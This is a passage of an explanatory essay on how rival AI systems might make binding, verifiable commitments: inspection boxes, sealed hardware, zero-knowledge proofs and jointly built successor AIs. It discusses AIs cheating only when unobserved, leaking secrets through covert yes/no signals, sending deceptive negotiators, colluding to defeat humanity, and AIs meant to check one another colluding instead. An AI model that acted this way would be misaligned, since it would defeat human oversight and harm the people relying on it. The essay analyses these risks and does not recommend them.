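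The plan would fail if AI 2 could only claim to be strong, because a weak AI 2 would make the same claim and collect 0.6 instead of 0.1. Economists call a plan incentive compatible if nobody can gain from such a lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a 2013 theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, in which players can make conditional commitments but cannot prove what they know. Those players can reach only incentive-compatible outcomes, a limit that verifiable disclosure removes. The limit matters because in some bargaining, including a well-known case where a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, no incentive-compatible plan secures every worthwhile trade.

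DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem states that the players can reach any outcome the game allows, as long as it gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment. These outcomes include every efficient one, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the paper, addresses the suspicion that the condition is unnecessary, since players who can prove what they know often reveal it anyway. Its counterexamples include the two countries on the verge of war.

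The theorem also allows bad outcomes. A device carries out its threats even when they hurt its owner, so AI 1's device could threaten to pick one of AI 2's two possible weak points at random and attack it. AI 1 would lose an average of 0.025 from this, but AI 2 would lose 0.125, and a strong AI 2's payoff from a fight would fall to 0.375. A plan that gave a strong AI 2 only 0.4 could then be stable, even though a strong AI 2 would have got 0.5 without any devices. Two AIs with perfect commitment still have to bargain over which plan to adopt.

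The result depends most on the commitment being binding. AI 1 must be unable to change its device once it has seen the weak point, and the device must control everything AI 1 could do with the information. If the device governs how the prize is divided but not what AI 1 does next year, AI 1 could attack AI 2 then. The device also cannot restrain a thief who takes the information from AI 1. None of this can happen in the model, because the game contains every action that matters.

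### Writing the devices as programs

A device that accepts only an exact match is as fragile as Tennenholtz's program, which would fail over an extra blank space. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that accepts any partner that behaves properly. It runs the other program to see whether that program would reveal its information and keep to the plan. If the other program does the same, the checking could go on forever. To prevent this, they adapt a method of Oesterheld's in which a program has a small probability ε, at each step, of cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes matching programs do this at the same step.

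The shortcut makes the program slightly exploitable. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most *u* × [(1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1]. This is about 0.02 when ε is 1 percent and *u* is 1. The program will also occasionally reveal its owner's information to a cheat.

The programs must not be able to tell whether they are running in the actual game or inside another program's check. Otherwise a program could cooperate during the checks and cheat in the game. The same problem arises if a copy of an AI can recognise that it is being tested.

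If an AI's commitments sit in its weights, a rival has to read the weights to check those commitments. By then it has seen everything else in them, so any condition on disclosure comes too late. The practical designs all try to let something examine the weights without showing them to the rival.

### Copies that inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full but cannot act outside the box. They work out what each AI's device would do and reveal, then report this to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside. This requires no arbitrator, because the AIs and their copies make all the decisions and the box only provides security.

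If the box works, neither original ever holds the other's weights, so neither can run them as a worker, search them for weaknesses or test messages on them. In the dispute over the prize, the copies could report AI 2's strength without revealing its weak point. That is safer for AI 2 than letting AI 1 learn the weak point and trusting its promise not to exploit it.

But AI 1's copy has read everything and wants AI 1 to win. Even if the box may release only a yes or a no, AI 1 and its copy could agree beforehand that "yes" means the weak point is in the first location and "no" means it is in the second. The box could require both copies to approve the answer, and AI 2's copy would then block a false one. But AI 1's copy could still force a deletion if the weak point is in one location and not if it is in the other, so AI 1 could learn the location from whether a report came out.

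The more answers the box gives, the more can leak this way. A message of 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 332 yes-or-no answers to spell out, so an elaborate attack would be hard to leak. A reservation value is much easier to leak, because ten answers are enough to pick out one price from a thousand, as in the search on a copy. An agreement would therefore need to fix the questions and their number before the copies meet, and count later inspections towards the total.

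Both sides also have to trust the box, and neither should trust one that the other built. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a possible substitute, secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

### Negotiators in a closed arena

Forum readers who discussed the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate argued over a design that keeps the AIs' weights out of the exchange. One commenter repeated the objection that sharing source code creates security risks and gives each AI a reason to send false code. Another answered that the AIs don't need to receive each other's code. Each could write a separate negotiating program and send it into a closed arena, where the two programs would inspect each other's code, settle on terms and release only the result. Both sides would want to send negotiators that are easy to read and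 faithful to their owners' goals. The owners themselves could remain inscrutable, so even humans could bargain this way.

The first commenter replied that this describes a civilization, and that rebel superintelligences would have no neutral party to punish cheats. The obvious move for each would be to send a negotiator that did not know its owner's real goals, let it win the largest concessions it could, and break the agreement later. The commenter thought Hotz would expect a series of betrayals in which ten AIs defeat humanity together, then nine turn on the tenth, and so on.

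The defender accepted from the start that both sides must expect the verdict to be respected, but treated this as a separate question. The details of the negotiation matter only if someone will respect the verdict, and if everyone will, then exposed weaknesses, lies and inscrutable owners are no longer obstacles. When the first commenter asked what would make the AIs respect it, the defender said that intelligent AIs could learn whether the other side would, as they learn anything else. Lying about this would waste resources on conflict, which both sides would have reason to avoid.

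The defender is right that the arena addresses Hotz's complaint about access. A rival that never receives the AI's weights can't search them for weaknesses, use them to learn how to influence the AI, or run a copy. The rival might still learn the AI's limit from the negotiator's code, unless the AI sent a negotiator committed to a price above that limit.

The first commenter is right that the arena gives up evidence of whether an AI will keep its word. That evidence is in the AI's weights, and a negotiator's code is evidence only about the negotiator. The arena therefore doesn't solve Fearon's commitment problem. It suits agreements that are enforced some other way, such as by a court or by having both sides hand the money to the negotiators before they start.

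### A jointly built successor

Two AIs could go further and hand over everything they control. Forum writers have for years discussed a design in which the two AIs agree on how a new AI will make decisions, watch each other build it, transfer their resources to it and shut down, which leaves the successor with nobody to betray.

The AIs can program the successor so that neither loses anything by transferring its resources first. If AI 1 transfers its resources and AI 2 doesn't, the successor acts exactly as AI 1 would have, so AI 1 has lost nothing. Critics replied that both sides need some way to see that a transfer has happened, and that some assets, such as legal privileges, can't be transferred in small steps.

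In the formal version, each player submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the joint plans match, the successor carries out that plan; otherwise, each player uses its fallback. The forum writers argued that this allows the same outcomes as letting programs read each other.

Neither AI has to show its own weights for this, and once the merger is complete, no separate rival remains to exploit them. The risk comes while the successor is being built. To be as capable as its parents, it needs their skills, and if they supply those by contributing their weights, each may see the other's. If the merger then falls through, both leave with their weights exposed. The parents also have to agree on how much the successor should favor each one's goals, so an AI whose limit is known will probably get a poor share. They could leave part of that decision to the successor. In the dispute over the prize, it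 could read AI 2's weights after both parents had shut down, and set the shares according to how strong AI 2 is.

Each side has to trust the construction process and believe that the other has kept no hidden copy or undeclared assets. An AI that works for a company would also need the company to give up control of whatever the AI manages.

### An inspector in sealed hardware

A less drastic option is an inspector that reads the weights, delivers a verdict and is then erased. The inspector could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that shields the programs inside it from everyone outside, including the machine's owner. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

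*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes such hardware for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay. In the paper's model, an inventor without the hardware reveals nothing and develops the idea alone, earning only part of its value. With the hardware, each side sends in an AI agent. The inventor's agent explains the invention, the buyer's agent checks it, and they bargain. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor; otherwise it deletes the session.

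Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 without it. The model splits the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the buyer 30. Without the hardware, the inventor would get 40 and the buyer nothing.

Two AIs that inspect each other need stricter rules than an inventor selling a secret. The inventor wants to hand over the secret once the buyer pays, but each AI's weights have to stay secret even if the deal succeeds. The hardware therefore has to erase the weights whether or not the deal succeeds, and release only the verdict.

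Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that people periodically break into real secure hardware. Their remedy is to split the secret among several providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. Let *p* be the chance that a given provider's breach leaves a detectable trace, *V* the value of the secret and *C* the penalty for a provider that gets caught. The whole group escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and each member would gain *V*/*k*. Collusion doesn't pay if

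(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *V*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] × *C*.

With a 50 percent chance of detection for each provider and a penalty of $10 million, the limits are:

| Providers that must collude | Chance that nobody notices | Most valuable secret they can safely hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10 million |
| 2 | 25% | $60 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | $210 million |
| 4 | 6.25% | $600 million |

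In the earlier illustrations, a leaked copy cost its owner $20 million in ordinary competition and $500 million in a contest that could be decided permanently. Two providers would be enough in the first case and four in the second. The calculation assumes that a penalty deters the providers, which may not hold if a government orders them to cooperate. It also assumes that they fail independently, which they would not if they all used the same flawed chip. Splitting a secret is also harder while an inspector is running the AI than while the secret is in storage.

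As long as the hardware stays secure, the rival can learn only the verdict and can't copy the AI, search it or practice against it. If the hardware fails, the rival may get the whole file and every advantage that full disclosure would have given it.

The two sides also have to agree on the inspector. AI 2 would worry that an inspector from AI 1 might smuggle something out, and AI 1 that one from AI 2 might approve anything. They could use an open-weight model that both have studied, though it might be a worse inspector than one either side could supply.

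### Would an AI know that it was in a sealed room?

A language model does the same calculation whether or not it runs inside secure hardware, so its only information about its surroundings comes from its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether this matters. They had ten models act as an inventor's agent answering a buyer's agent, and another model scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

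The models' average score was 0.30 when the prompt said the conversation was not in secure hardware, and 0.45 when it said the conversation was, without any proof. Adding an attestation that passed raised the average only slightly, to 0.47, while one that failed cut it to 0.09. All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but the effect of a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, whereas GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

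So a rival could draw out secrets by falsely claiming that the room was secure, and an honest host could prove that it was and still get little openness in return. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park gave AI players a private channel of this kind and expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

None of the 2,000 runs in the main experiment used real secure hardware, and the attestations were invented. Bottazzi and Park point out that in a real sealed session, nobody outside could read the replies to score them. They also assume a model that reveals more feels safer, although some models may be guarded for other reasons. An AI could avoid depending on its copy's judgement by fixing in advance what the copy may reveal and what proof the copy needs first.

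### Proving a verdict without a room

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove to someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI could publish a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. It could then prove that an agreed inspection program, run on the weights with that fingerprint, returned the verdict "keeps its agreements". The weights would never leave the AI's own hardware, so the rival would have no sealed room to break into, and neither side would have to trust a chipmaker.

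The rival would have to trust the mathematics and the inspection program. Since the AI runs the program itself, it knows what the program looks for and could retrain itself to pass.

The calculation to be proved is also very large. If the program requested 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, the model would perform about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The proof would have to cover all of them, and proving a calculation takes far more computing power than doing it. Two AIs might be able to prove something about a small negotiating program long before they could prove anything about themselves.

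Proofs and sealed inspectors let AI 1 learn that some message would make AI 2 break its word, without learning the message itself. In an ordinary inspection, AI 1 would search for the message and keep what it found. Knowing that the message exists is enough for AI 1 to refuse the deal, but AI 1 could still start its own search, more confident that there is something to find.

### Better analysis makes a narrow report more revealing

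A proof can reveal little by itself, but a rival will combine it with everything else it knows. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this danger in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that the same analysis that detects an undeclared run can extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival that combined those reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring might learn when the next model is due.

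Even one-word verdicts could give a rival AI extra information. If AI 2 has to prove after every change to its weights that it still keeps its agreements, AI 1 learns how often AI 2 updates itself. AI 1 might also infer from a sudden run of proofs that AI 2 has found a weakness and is trying to repair it. AI 1 can also store the reports and analyze them again with better tools, though a verdict contains much less to find than a full copy of the weights does.

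Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they aren't supposed to see. The inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers should also test how much information leaks when the inspecting side asks repeatedly or adds data from other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

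Daley also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A side that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. The other side then asks for more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this worse, because the inspected side has to assume that its rival will draw the most damaging conclusions it can. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both sides would sign. Daley supports this with history and reasoning but does not measure the effect.

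The two sides must decide for themselves how much doubt to tolerate, because no technique can settle that. In early 1963, before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, not seismologists' estimates. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. An AI that wanted to see more of its rival's weights could use the same tactic, rejecting each narrow verdict as inadequate.

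### How much does each side need to see?

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, tested how much players need to see of each other to cooperate. Eight simple programs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. One program always cooperated, one always refused, and others decided by predicting what their opponent would do.

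Each program received only a clue about which of the eight it was facing. A transparency of 0 meant the clue was worthless, and 1 meant it identified the opponent exactly. The programs also had a caution level. At 0.8, for instance, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and clues based on how the opponents behaved, both sides refused in every stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became stable at 0.48. In simulations where more successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating at 0.48 and above. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the clues came from the text of the programs. When the programs required certainty, only full transparency worked.

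This suggests that two AIs willing to accept some risk might cooperate after a fairly narrow inspection. The exact thresholds would not carry over to real AIs, because they depend on a game with two moves and a list of eight programs known to both sides. The results for two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. When the team assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between AIs as a possible danger, since AIs that are supposed to check each other's work could collude. They suggest that developers control how much such AIs can learn about one another.

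They also prove that what each side sees can matter more than how much it sees. A player has an undetectable deviation if it can change its behavior without changing what the other side observes. If both players can always do this, then in any stable pair of programs they behave as they would have without transparency, however much else the clues reveal. An AI has an undetectable deviation if its rival tests it only on a known set of questions, because it can behave differently on every other question.

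The prompt can leave a similar gap, because the owner could rewrite it after the inspection without changing the weights. To close this gap, the AI would have to prove that it would keep the agreement whatever its prompt said.
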